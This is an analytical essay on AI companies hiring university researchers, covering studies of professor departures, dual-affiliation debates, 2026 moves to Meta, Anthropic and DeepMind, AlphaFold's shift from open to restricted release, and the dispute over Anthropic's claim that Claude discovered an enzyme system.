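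Gofman and Jin also argue against local causes, such as a slump in the city or the loss of a professor's introductions to nearby investors. About 87% of AI founders set up their companies in a different city from their university, and when all departures are counted together, the decline appears only among these founders. But when tenured professors left four to six years before students graduated, there was also a significant decline among founders who stayed in the city. Because so few founders stayed, their proportional decline was larger than that of founders who moved.

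Another possibility is that graduates took good jobs instead of starting companies, perhaps with the employers that had hired their professors. There would then be fewer founders, but the students might be no worse off. Gofman and Jin consider this unlikely, because companies would not need four to six years to discover a university's graduates. Also, if professors' own start-ups were hiring the best students, one would expect fewer student founders when those start-ups raised more money, but Gofman and Jin found no such fall. But they did not track graduates who became employees. Career histories like those Miserocchi and colleagues compiled could settle the question.

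A more direct test of the decline theory would use professors who left *after* the students graduated. Those departures cannot have affected what the students learned, so if they were also associated with fewer founders, something else was wrong with the department. The main analysis includes only departures before graduation. On the available evidence, losing senior AI professors probably reduces the number of AI companies that graduate students found, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

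Start-ups are also a narrow measure of harm, since very few students start one. The study did not measure the quality of teaching or research. Gofman and Jin say they leave out the short-term economic benefits of the departures and their long-term effect on welfare, though they report that the departing professors' own start-ups raised an average of $23 million in less than two years. Because they counted only tenured and tenure-track professors, they would miss most of a loss like Carnegie Mellon's. They recorded only six professors joining Uber from all North American universities in 15 years.

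### The argument that movement spreads knowledge

Many roboticists saw Uber's hiring as good news. Vijay Kumar of the University of Pennsylvania told Popular Science that if the brain drain ran in the opposite direction, he would be in the wrong field. He expected companies' interest to attract students and eventually to show how much basic research the companies' products still needed. Even Whittaker, who had warned of a "research drought", said he hadn't spent his life creating technology for it to gather dust in a basement.

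People who leave can also bring experience back. According to Campus Technology's *Deal with Carnegie Mellon Pits Uber Against Google* (2015), Moore had left Carnegie Mellon for Google and built up its Pittsburgh office. He returned in 2014 to lead the School of Computer Science, and was dean when Uber hired from the university. But most AI researchers who leave universities stay in industry. Professors who keep a university post might pass on what they learn at a company while still there. Gofman and Jin's data could be used to test this by comparing the 70 who kept a post with the 141 who left completely, but their main estimates combine the two groups.

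What people bring back also depends on what their employer lets them discuss. Uber asked its new staff to sign nondisclosure agreements. Rich Mahoney, who ran robotics at the research institute SRI International, said hundreds of talented roboticists in Silicon Valley no longer took part in the wider robotics community.

Companies and universities can exchange knowledge without anyone changing jobs. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) cites research from other fields finding that papers written jointly by company and university researchers had more impact than papers by either group alone, though it cautions that AI may be different. Uber's partnerships offer a small comparison. It hired nobody from the University of Arizona's optics college, and by March 2016 the two had joint research under way, while its partnership with Carnegie Mellon had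 produced no joint research.

For students, the clearest benefit is jobs. Uber's chief product officer, Jeff Holden, said that the new centre gave Carnegie Mellon's graduates a good local employer. Le Goues (2015), a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon but not a roboticist, agreed in *Industry vs. Academia, or, the Grey Lady Misses the Point* that the hiring was mostly good for Pittsburgh, and saw it as proof that publicly funded research creates jobs. She was less worried about professors leaving than about companies drawing students away from research. A summer research project paid $15 an hour, or about $7,000 for twelve weeks of full-time work, while an internship at Facebook could pay $20,000 and lead to a job offer of more than $100,000. Students who took the internship missed experience that might have interested them in research and would have strengthened any later application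 for a doctorate.

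## Professors who left or took leave for AI companies, from the 2018 dispute to 2026

In 2018, Facebook was promoting dual appointments, or "dual affiliation", which were supposed to spare universities the kind of loss caused by Uber's hiring in Pittsburgh three years earlier. Computer scientists disagreed publicly over whether these appointments protected universities or weakened them. By 2026, most of the attention had shifted to professors who resigned or took leave, but people still disagreed about what a university loses when a professor is part-time or absent.

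### Facebook's case for dual affiliation

Axios reported in September 2018 that Facebook had hired at least a dozen AI researchers into dual roles. LeCun spent 80% of his time at the company, leaving about one working day a week for New York University. Many American universities let full-time professors do about a day a week of paid outside work, so his arrangement reversed the usual split.

Supporters of dual affiliation argue that universities and companies each have something the other lacks. Yue (2023), in a study of AI researchers affiliated with both, lists company funding, data sets, engineers and technical problems that researchers might otherwise be unable to use or not know about. A professor can bring some of this back to a university laboratory, and students gain a contact inside the company. Yue also warns that a company's interests can steer research towards applied problems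 that benefit the company but matter less to science.

Whether a university gains from such a deal depends on what the professor would have done without it. New York University gained a day a week of LeCun's time if he would otherwise have resigned, but lost four if he would have stayed full-time. The answer probably differs from one professor to the next, and nobody can observe it directly.

Facebook also said it avoided hiring too many people from any one faculty, so as not to deplete it. But a department can still lose most of its professors if competitors are hiring from it too. Gofman and Jin found that the average university had seven AI professors, so four companies that each hired one would take more than half.

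The proposal came at an awkward time for Facebook. Aleksandr Kogan, a University of Cambridge neuroscientist, had passed profile data from tens of millions of Facebook users to the parent company of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. After that scandal, Matthews (2018) asked in *Is the academy too close to Silicon Valley?* whether joint posts might be a workable and ethically defensible way for universities and technology companies to deal with each other. Joint posts have the advantage of a contract that both employers have seen, which a private side deal may lack. But the professor still has a conflict of interest, even if the contract makes it visible.

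### "You Cannot Serve Two Masters"

Ben Recht and Alexei Efros of Berkeley and David Forsyth of Illinois argued in a blog post, "You Cannot Serve Two Masters", that dual affiliation harms students and hinders research and innovation, according to Axios. The dispute is mainly about students' time with their supervisor, the ownership of ideas and the professor's loyalty.

Students lose time with their supervisor. A professor with six doctoral students who spends one eight-hour day a week at the university has 80 minutes for each student, before any teaching or committee work. Colleagues have to take on the courses, the admissions files and the students who need more help. The usual reply is that a student may learn more from a short weekly meeting with a leading researcher than from a long one with someone else. That may be true of an independent student near the end of a doctorate, but it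 is less convincing for a first-year student who doesn't yet know how to choose a problem.

When professors split their time between a university and a company, it can be hard to determine who owns their ideas. Companies generally require staff to hand over inventions related to their work, and universities have similar rules. If a student describes an idea to a professor at the university and the professor improves it at the company the next morning, both employers may have a claim to the result, and the student may not know whether it is safe to speak freely. Publication solves much of this problem because a published idea is open to everyone. Facebook's laboratory published a great deal in 2018, so this was less of a concern there than it would be at a company that keeps its methods secret.

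Loyalty matters most when the university's interests and the company's diverge. Professors review competitors' papers, advise governments and influence which topics students pursue. People rely on them partly because they have no financial stake in the outcome, but a professor who earns most of their income from Facebook does have one. Malik's account of being free to publish unflattering results at Facebook is evidence that the company did not censor its researchers at that time. Researchers may still have avoided certain questions of their own accord, and a company can withdraw such freedom whenever it likes. Tenure gives a professor some protection if that happens, which is one reason to prefer a dual appointment to a resignation.

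### Second jobs in the payroll records

Payroll records show how common second jobs are, but not how many are like the ones Facebook was offering. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of academic AI researchers with a second job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. Over the same periods, the share of the whole group's earnings that came from second jobs in industry rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. Among scientists in all fields, the share with second jobs did not change, and the share of income from those jobs stayed at about 5%.

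The economists conclude that moonlighting "has risen substantially". The share of people with second jobs rose by 16% in relative terms, but by less than two percentage points. Dividing the income share by the share of people gives a rough estimate of what the jobs paid. If nearly all the second jobs were in industry, the average one paid about 64% of an average academic AI researcher's total income in the earlier period and 66% in the later one. So the income share grew mostly because more people took second jobs. Based on average university pay of $87,000 in 2021, a typical second job would have paid roughly $60,000 a year, which is low by frontier lab standards.

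Someone like LeCun would probably not appear in these figures, because the data assign each person to their better-paid job. The figures mainly describe people with a university job and a lower-paid second job, including students and adjunct teachers whose other work may be unrelated to AI.

Akcigit and colleagues split the data at 2017 because the transformer appeared that year. But a steady rise since 2001 would also produce a higher average in the last five years than in the first sixteen, so the two averages are not evidence that anything changed in 2017.

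Since then the evidence has been anecdotal. According to Fortune (2025), in the years before ChatGPT many leading corporate labs, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's, let established academics keep their university posts at least part-time. Some professors told the magazine that these arrangements were as common as ever. Bari of New York University said they had declined because competition for talent had grown so intense. Both could be right about their own departments. A company rushing to release a model has more reason to want a researcher full-time than one whose lab mainly produces papers.

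### How many professors left in 2026

The Atlantic reportedly counted at least 22 professors who left for AI companies or took leave to join them in 2026, and at least 80 current or former professors working at four companies. The 80 may include people who left their universities a decade ago. If all 22 joined those four companies, they would make up more than a quarter of the 80.

The 22 professors are a small share of the profession. Computing departments in the 2025 Taulbee Survey employed more than 3,500 professors, so 22 is about 0.6% of them, and the true share is lower if some of the 22 came from other subjects. Even if the magazine missed two out of every three moves, the share would be under 2%. But only some computing professors specialize in AI. If a fifth do, 22 departures would be about 3% of those specialists, which is not trivial for one year.

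The magazine's count is also not obviously a record. Gofman and Jin found 40 departures a year in 2017 and 2018, but they searched systematically and included founders and professors who kept a university post. A magazine is more likely to notice people who are already well known. Comparing the two counts therefore can't show whether departures have risen or fallen since 2018.

Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, said that faculty departures had increased sharply in 2026 and that the knock-on effects were far more serious than most people realised. 张 quotes him in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of a July 2026 report by the technology news site The Information. Gonzalez is well placed to judge his own department and its closest rivals, but companies most want to hire from those departments, so his impression may not hold for computer science as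 a whole.

The count of 22 combines resignations with leave, though universities can lose much more work when a professor resigns. If all 22 took leave and came back after two years, universities would lose 44 years of professors' work. If all 22 resigned with 20 years of their careers left, the loss would be 440 years, minus whatever their replacements contributed.

### Three professors who joined Meta through one start-up

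In late June 2026 Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor known for her work on computer security, announced that she was joining Meta's Superintelligence Labs as a vice-president of AI research. 华尔街见闻's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta* describes her as the most cited scholar in her field and reports that professors Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of Illinois went with her. The three had founded Virtue AI, a start-up that tests companies' AI agents with automated attacks and blocks unsafe actions while the agents run. Other Virtue AI staff also joined Meta.

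*Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the founders were to stress-test and improve Meta's AI safety protocols. According to 华尔街见闻, Meta planned to put AI into products used by billions of people and had to persuade regulators and the public that its models could resist misuse.

Koyejo moved to Meta from Stanford and Li from Illinois, as press lists say, but both already had a start-up, Virtue AI, alongside their professorships. 雷峰网's *为什么是 Virtue AI？* reports that at least one other company had expressed interest in buying it. If Meta had not made an offer, the three might have sold to someone else or kept building Virtue AI, and it is far from certain that they would have spent more time at their universities.

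Reporters also disagreed about whether the deal was an acquisition, as 雷峰网 called it, or poaching, as Hutchinson did. The label affects the statistics, because an analyst who counts company purchases rather than people may not record that three professors left three universities. If all three were among The Atlantic's 22, this one deal accounted for about one in seven of the year's departures.

The deal lasted little more than three months. On 2 October, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that the two sides had separated. A Meta spokesperson said that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned". The split alone doesn't show whether each founder stayed at Meta, went back to the start-up or returned to campus. But a list compiled in July and never revised would still show Koyejo and Li as professors who left for Meta.

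### Other moves and the reasons for them

Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California took academic leave in March 2026 to join Google DeepMind, according to 张. He had been working on training small open models with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. The physicist Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic in July. Two professors at Stanford's business school, Andrew Hall and the economist Chad Jones, were also away. The school's dean, Sarah Soule, told Business Insider she worried about losing faculty (The News International, *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI*, 2026).

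Zhang attributes the departures mainly to computing power, because leading AI research needs more of it than nearly any university can supply. Soule also cites data and the prospect of stock market listings, which would let staff sell their shares. These explanations fit the circumstances, but they come mostly from people who stayed behind. A dean has reason to stress advantages that no university could match, and professors who leave have reason to talk publicly about compute rather than money. Those two motives are hard to separate, since the companies with the most chips also tend to offer the most valuable shares.

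Access to compute also explains some of these moves better than others. Someone who studies how very large models learn can hardly do that work outside an AI company. Jain's work on small models needed much less compute, so a larger budget may have been as much a chance to change subject as a way to continue his research. The Virtue AI founders already had their own company, but Meta could give them access to its models and the systems around them.

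### What leave allows, and who comes back

Rules on leave differ between universities, but two kinds are common in the United States. A sabbatical is paid leave that professors earn through years of service, and they must usually return for a period afterwards or repay the salary. Unpaid leave normally lasts a year, with a second year if the university agrees. The university can use the money it saves then to hire a temporary lecturer, but it can't permanently replace a professor who may return.

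A time limit on leave works only if the university enforces it. Jared Kaplan, a physicist who co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and is now its chief science officer, remained on leave from his professorship at Johns Hopkins years later, according to BCG. A university gains little by forcing such a person to choose between the two jobs, because he would probably resign. While he is on leave, the university keeps a connection to a leading company and some chance that he will return, but his department goes without a full-time physicist.

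Gonzalez expects most of his colleagues on leave at AI labs to stay there. He told The Information that professors would ideally bring technical experience from industry back to their students. But he said that if he had a company's research resources, it would be really hard to get him to return to working with graduate students on very limited equipment.

The way companies pay their staff supports his prediction. Employees commonly receive share awards in instalments over four years and forfeit the remainder if they leave early. A professor who returns after two years typically gives up about half of the award. If the company is expected to go public soon, that half may be worth more than the professor would earn in the rest of an academic career. A longer leave also makes the professor's skills and contacts more dependent on systems that a university doesn't have.

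Some professors go back, as Fei-Fei Li did. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, took leave in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI and returned after two years. Much of his research is mathematical and needs no large computers, so he had less to lose by returning than someone who trains models. Levinstein, the Illinois philosopher, needs even less equipment and still gave up his post to join Anthropic, so access to compute cannot fully explain who leaves and who returns.

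The only systematic figure, the 70% of leavers in the payroll data who stayed in industry, is a poor guide to people on leave. Most of those leavers were young, and many had never held a permanent post. Professors on leave have one to return to, which should make them more likely to go back. But the figure also predates the largest pay offers, which could keep more of them in industry. Gonzalez's forecast is plausible for colleagues who joined frontier labs in 2026. It can be checked against records universities already hold by about 2028, when most of their leave should have run out.

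### Doctoral students and admissions

A two-year leave is a small part of a professor's career but 40% of a five-year doctorate. Students whose supervisor goes on leave can keep meeting by video call, find a second supervisor, or change topic and start again with someone else. Video calls depend on how much time the company allows the supervisor, and changing topic is a serious setback for anyone past the first year or two.

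Uncertainty about a professor's plans can itself be a problem. When 张 wrote about Koyejo's move, it was unclear whether Koyejo would keep teaching at Stanford or take full leave. His group also worked on open models, and one of his doctoral students had built the open model Marin 32B. A student whose supervisor may leave has to decide whether to look for another before knowing whether it is necessary. The remaining faculty have to decide whether they can take the student on, often while covering the absent professor's courses.

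Prospective students face a similar problem. They apply to a department partly because of one or two professors, and someone who applies in December may find that one of them has left by the following autumn. Gofman and Jin found that fewer graduates founded AI companies after senior professors left, which suggests that departures can harm later students too, though their data end in 2018.

Professors are also becoming warier of doctoral students who might leave early for company jobs. The Information reported that Naomi Saphra, who was about to become an assistant professor at Boston University, received a flood of emails from prospective doctoral students well before the December deadline. Plenty of people still wanted to start a doctorate, at least in her field, natural language processing. But she planned to weigh their qualifications against the risk of their leaving early, which she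 would not have had to consider so carefully a couple of years before.

Her caution makes sense for a new professor. She has a few years to build a record before the university decides on tenure, and a student who leaves after eighteen months may take a half-finished project along. But the applicants most likely to get company offers are often the strongest, so a professor who avoids them to protect her lab may end up with weaker students. It is also hard to tell from an application who will stay, since every candidate has a reason to promise to. A supervisor could reduce the risk by giving new students shorter projects that are worth publishing even if the student leaves, but this would delay the slow, uncertain work that a doctorate is supposed to leave time for.

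## Biologists at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI

Biologists were leaving universities for companies long before AI labs began to hire them. A biologist who joins Anthropic today might otherwise have joined a drug company, in which case the university would have lost them anyway. Frontier labs add to a brain drain in biology only if they hire people who would have stayed in universities, or if the biologists they hire contribute less to science than they would have at a biotechnology company.

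### The older route into biotechnology

Scientists held university and company roles at the same time, and did prize-winning research in companies, before frontier AI labs existed. In 1976 Herbert Boyer co-founded Genentech, which used genetically altered bacteria to make medicines, while remaining a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. In 1983 Kary Mullis, a chemist at the biotechnology company Cetus, invented PCR, now the standard method for copying DNA, and he won a Nobel Prize for it ten years later.

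Biologists who have worked in industry can also return to universities, and they can be strong candidates, particularly if the company let them publish. Marc Tessier-Lavigne, a neuroscientist, led research at Genentech for years, later became president of Stanford, and now runs the drug company Xaira Therapeutics, according to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026).

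The payroll figures cover scientists in all fields, so they give only a rough idea of how common the older route is among biologists. They also count hospitals and non-profit institutes as industry, which is a particular problem for biology because so many life scientists work there. For example, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, pays the salaries of scientists who run university laboratories, so payroll records could place such a scientist in "industry" even if they never changed laboratories.

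Frontier labs differ from biotechnology companies mainly in what they want biologists to produce. Biotechnology companies usually hire biologists to help develop drugs or tests. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads life sciences at Anthropic, told the SynBioBeta conference in May 2026 that most of his team's effort went into training the company's AI model, Claude, to match or exceed human experts across biology.

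That work needs biologists because few questions in biology have clear answers. A computer can check a proof or run a program, but experts may disagree about what an experiment means. Kauderer-Abrams said there was often no single source of truth to train on, so his team has to find problems where specialists agree closely enough for their judgement to serve as a training signal.

A biologist's knowledge can reach far more people through a model than through one drug programme, including people at universities. But the company decides who can use the model and at what price. It can also move its staff to work unrelated to biology, as happened to the scientist who led AlphaFold.

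### John Jumper and the data behind AlphaFold

John Jumper finished a doctorate in theoretical chemistry at the University of Chicago in 2017 and joined DeepMind in London the same year. He was a new graduate, not a professor, and American payroll data would not show where he went.

Constantin (2026), in *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*, quotes Jumper as saying that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, "took a real chance" by letting him lead AlphaFold, the company's protein project, six months after his doctorate. A new PhD in the life sciences usually spends several years as a postdoctoral researcher before leading a group. For someone in Jumper's position, early responsibility may have been as attractive as a company salary.

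AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the order of its amino acids. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold up, and their shape largely determines what they do. Determining a shape experimentally, with X-rays or electron microscopes, may take months or years. Reading the order of the amino acids is much easier, so a reliable way to predict the shape from it would save researchers a lot of work.

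AlphaFold 2, the version that made the project famous, first searches databases for related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other. A neural network combines this evidence with patterns it has learned from known structures. It then predicts each atom's position and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

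DeepMind trained the network on about 170,000 known structures, collected by other researchers, from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971. Leading journals require authors to deposit their structures there, and most contributors worked at universities and public institutes. The sequence databases were public too, and Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University, one of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 34 authors, had helped build one of them.

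Academics also created the competition that tested AlphaFold. John Moult of the University of Maryland co-founded the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in which teams regularly predict protein structures that experimenters have determined but not yet released. AlphaFold 2 dominated the 2020 round, and Moult said it had "largely solved" the problem. Moult thinks DeepMind chose protein folding because it could find out clearly whether it had succeeded, according to Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (2026).

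AlphaFold is good evidence that a company can make a major contribution to biology, but not that companies could do so without universities. DeepMind brought engineers, compute and a large team with one goal, but universities had trained many of its scientists, and decades of largely public research had produced the data AlphaFold was trained on.

### From open code to a closed model

In 2021 DeepMind published AlphaFold 2 in *Nature* and released its code. It also opened a free database of predicted structures with the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public body, and later expanded it to more than 200 million proteins, as 字母榜's *哈萨比斯过河拆桥？* (2026) recounts. DeepMind limited the trained network to non-commercial use until early 2022. Although universities had lost Jumper, biologists everywhere could use what he had built.

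AlphaFold 3, published in *Nature* in May 2024, also predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and other molecules, including potential drugs. This time DeepMind did not release the code. It offered an outline of the algorithm and a website where researchers could run a small number of predictions a day. DeepMind restricted which molecules they could test and prohibited commercial use.

More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest to *Nature*. They argued that other researchers could not properly check or build on the result without the code, and that the journal had departed from its own rules on sharing it. The editors replied that much research takes place in companies and that refusing such papers would leave more of it unpublished. They also cited concerns about biological misuse.

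Days after publishing AlphaFold 3, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It did so in November 2024, but on narrower terms than for AlphaFold 2. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but academics had to apply to DeepMind for the trained parameters, without which the code can't reproduce the published predictions.

The protest may have sped up the release, though DeepMind might have planned one anyway. Academic groups and other companies were building their own versions from the published description. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released one, Boltz-1, in the same month and allowed commercial use. Withholding the code therefore mostly delayed other researchers rather than stopping them.

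DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded in 2021 to discover drugs, stood to gain from the restrictions. A program that predicts how a drug binds to a protein is worth more to a drug company if competitors don't have it. In February 2026 Isomorphic reported that it had a drug-design system considerably more accurate than AlphaFold 3. It did not release the model or enough detail for others to rebuild it.

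AlphaFold 2 in 2021 and AlphaFold 3 in 2024 came from the same company and shared several leading authors, so the move from universities to a company can't by itself explain why AlphaFold 3 was less open. The obvious difference is that AlphaFold 3 was closer to a product. But the scientists' employment still mattered, because the company could tighten the terms between versions. A university group that had built AlphaFold 2 would probably have found it harder to withhold the next version.

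### The AlphaFold team disperses

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. Most of the original AlphaFold paper's authors had moved to other teams over the previous year, according to 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story. Some had joined projects built around Gemini, Google's general AI model, and others worked on enzyme design, genomics or nuclear fusion. Another group had gone to Isomorphic.

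Nearly a quarter of the authors who had been full-time DeepMind employees had left the company altogether, or about eight people if the newspaper was counting from the 2021 paper. They were not necessarily biologists leaving the field, since the authors included software engineers and machine learning researchers, and the summary names only three of those who left.

DeepMind disputed that there had been a sudden break. Randolph reports that a spokesperson told Scientific American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier, and that the public database and prediction website remained available.

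Two Chinese articles report the company's explanation differently. 凤凰网科技 quotes Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, as saying that its strategy of organising each project around one clear scientific goal had changed. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (爱范儿, 2026) reports him as saying that the science team had kept its direction and widened its scope. Both accounts could be true, because DeepMind still works on proteins, enzymes and genomes but now puts more effort into general systems, based on Gemini, meant to help scientists with many different problems.

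That is a substantial change for biologists who might join. The AlphaFold team was like an unusually well-funded university group, with several years to answer one question. A biologist on a Gemini project may instead spend that time improving a tool that others use to answer their own questions.

Jumper had moved furthest from biology. Earlier in 2026, he and another AlphaFold author, Jonas Adler, had joined an internal team to improve Google's coding AI. In June Jumper announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, and Adler and a third AlphaFold author, Alexander Pritzel, went too. Google had already moved two of the three to coding, so DeepMind's protein research lost less from their resignations than the headlines about a Nobel laureate suggested. Constantin reports that both companies confirmed Jumper's departure and that he planned to rest before starting. It was not clear from the announcement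 whether he would return to biology.

Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) rightly describes Jumper's departure as a move from one lab to another. No university lost staff when the three men changed employers. Including these moves in a list of scientists "leaving for AI companies" would count Jumper twice, in 2017 and 2026, though he left academia only once. Competition between the labs could still affect universities indirectly if it raises the salaries they have to match.

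Many outside scientists weren't alarmed by the breakup. Researchers elsewhere had already reproduced and extended much of the work, and Moult wasn't surprised that DeepMind wanted a new mission after reaching its goal. He also listed open problems, such as predicting how proteins switch between shapes as they work. University groups can pursue these with the tools DeepMind released in 2021, but they will get less help from the people who know those tools best.

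### Who works on biology at Anthropic and OpenAI

Kauderer-Abrams came to Anthropic in mid-2025 from a diagnostics start-up that he ran. Jonah Cool, who leads Anthropic's life sciences partnerships, trained as a cell biologist and geneticist (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute*). He previously worked at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation that funds biology. Neither man gave up a professorship to join Anthropic.

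In April 2026 Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, an eight-month-old start-up with eight employees. R&D World puts the price at roughly $400 million in Anthropic stock, or $50 million per employee, though the purchase also included any software they had built. The founders, computational biologists who had worked at Genentech, were developing AI tools to choose drug targets, design molecules and plan clinical trials. Anthropic was recruiting these scientists from the biotechnology industry, for which they had probably left universities or passed up university careers some time before.

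The research staff have closer ties to academic biology. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, 2026) has six authors, all at Anthropic. Two of them, Matthew Durrant and Nicholas Perry, were the lead authors on a 2024 paper from the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory that works with Stanford and two campuses of the University of California. That paper described a new way to rearrange DNA, based on a molecule they had found in bacteria. A third, Peter Yoon, had published on the evolution of CRISPR enzymes with Jennifer Doudna's laboratory at Berkeley.

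These biologists were not famous professors, but their departures are the most likely to affect a university. They had recently made discoveries in a small field and were at a stage when many biologists apply to start their own groups. As professors, they might each have trained a dozen or more doctoral students over a career. But they might not have become professors, because academic biology has far fewer permanent jobs than people trained for them.

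OpenAI's biology staff have attracted much less coverage. The company has a model for life scientists, GPT-Rosalind. It has done much of its experimental work through partners. In 2025, for example, it reported that a specialised model had redesigned proteins used to turn adult cells into stem cells. Scientists at Retro Biosciences, a start-up in which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had invested, tested the proteins in their own laboratory. Working through partners allows a company to employ fewer biologists but gives it less control over the experiments.

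Anthropic also works with partners, and in February 2026 it announced agreements with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle. Goldman said the aim was to use AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision, for slow work such as analysing and labelling data. Grace Huynh of the Allen Institute said some analyses there took months. Anthropic said its work with Howard Hughes would include building specialised agents for laboratories and adapting its models to experimenters' needs.

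Partnership is a gentler way for a company to get biological expertise than hiring, because the scientists keep their jobs, their students and their choice of questions. Anthropic still benefits by learning from working scientists where its models fail. It is unclear from the public announcements whether the institutes can share everything they learn, or how much they would depend on Claude if Anthropic raised its prices or changed its terms.

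### The missing count

No public count shows how many biologists have moved from universities to frontier labs. Published summaries of The Atlantic's count do not break down the professors by field, and the payroll figures for AI researchers leave out people who publish mainly in biology. Surveys of new doctorates record graduates' fields and whether they went into industry, but the published tables do not separate frontier labs from drug companies.

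The remaining list is short and consists mostly of people who already worked in industry. Twelve came to Anthropic from other companies: Jumper, Adler, Pritzel, Kauderer-Abrams and the eight employees of Coefficient Bio, assuming that all eight joined after the purchase. None of the scientists named in this section is known to have resigned a professorship to join a frontier lab. Like other press counts, this list misses less prominent recruits, so it can't show that few biologists have left universities. It also doesn't support the claim that AI companies are emptying biology departments.

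Biologists' moves to frontier labs would not be hard to count. Analysts could match people who published biology papers in the past ten years to online job histories, as Miserocchi and colleagues did for computer scientists, and record moves to each lab. They would also need to count moves to biotechnology companies over the same period for comparison. If frontier labs were recruiting mostly from biotechnology companies, those companies would have more reason to complain than universities.

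### Anthropic's laboratory

Anthropic said it had been operating a biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area since the spring of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). SynBioBeta had mentioned the company's "wet labs" (laboratories for experiments with physical samples) in May, but news of the laboratory didn't spread until September.

Reports also differed about the laboratory's purpose. The News International's *Anthropic sets up biology lab to expand AI drug research* (2026) linked it to drug development, but Deutscher's *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying it was "not for drug discovery specifically". Anthropic has a separate programme to develop drugs for neglected diseases, which drug companies tend to avoid and universities and charities have long worked on.

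Anthropic says people do all the work in its laboratory at present, though Deutscher describes plans for robots controlled by Claude. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said Claude might run the equipment one day. Until then, Anthropic has a reason to keep hiring biologists, because each experiment Claude proposes needs someone with the skill to carry it out.

### A disputed enzyme system

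On 23 September Anthropic announced the laboratory's first discovery. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) said Claude had found the system with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. Outside biologists soon questioned whether it was a discovery, how much of it was Claude's work, and whether someone else had seen it first.

The search focused on reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists already use some of them as laboratory tools, and bacteria and their viruses contain many more whose purpose nobody knows. Conventional software finds relatives of known enzymes and sorts them by features a researcher specified beforehand. Yoon and colleagues argue that such software therefore misses oddities nobody thought to specify, and that human experts might spot them but can't read billions of sequences.

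About 950 Claude agents worked on the problem for 21 hours. From a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins, they collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases and picked out 3,500 candidate systems. They then wrote reports on the 20 that looked most interesting (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system*, 2026).

One candidate came from jumbo phages, viruses that infect bacteria and have unusually large genomes. An agent found that a known reverse transcriptase gene sat next to a second gene and a long row of repeated DNA segments, each about 200 letters long. The scientists named the family array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. When they infected bacteria with one of these phages, it copied the repeats into separate short pieces of RNA.

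The layout resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system in which stored pieces of viral DNA sit between repeats and guide an enzyme to its target. Scientists turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool, but nothing so far indicates that ART edits genes. The experiments with ART show that the virus makes RNA from its repeats, but not what the RNA is for. Bot Mutiny notes that, according to the technical report, the reverse transcriptase had not been shown to be active.

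Lucas Harrington, a biologist who co-founded the CRISPR company Mammoth Biosciences, objected to the word "discovery" in a post. He argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota also called the results preliminary.

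CRISPR's history partly supports both sides. Japanese researchers noticed its repeats in 1987, and they deserve credit for that. But other scientists took about twenty years to show that the system defends bacteria against viruses, and several more to turn it into an editing tool. Biologists have also found many odd repeats that led to no important discovery. ART is a new observation if nobody had published it before, but its importance depends on experiments that may take years. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT, took roughly this position when he called it "genuinely intriguing" and worth further investigation.

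The argument over how much the AI did on its own is more relevant to why AI companies hire biologists. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, treats the work as a major advance because the AI did it mostly on its own. Anthropic said its scientists had contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. But the technical report describes a later phase in which the scientists directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Amodei wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely" on its own.

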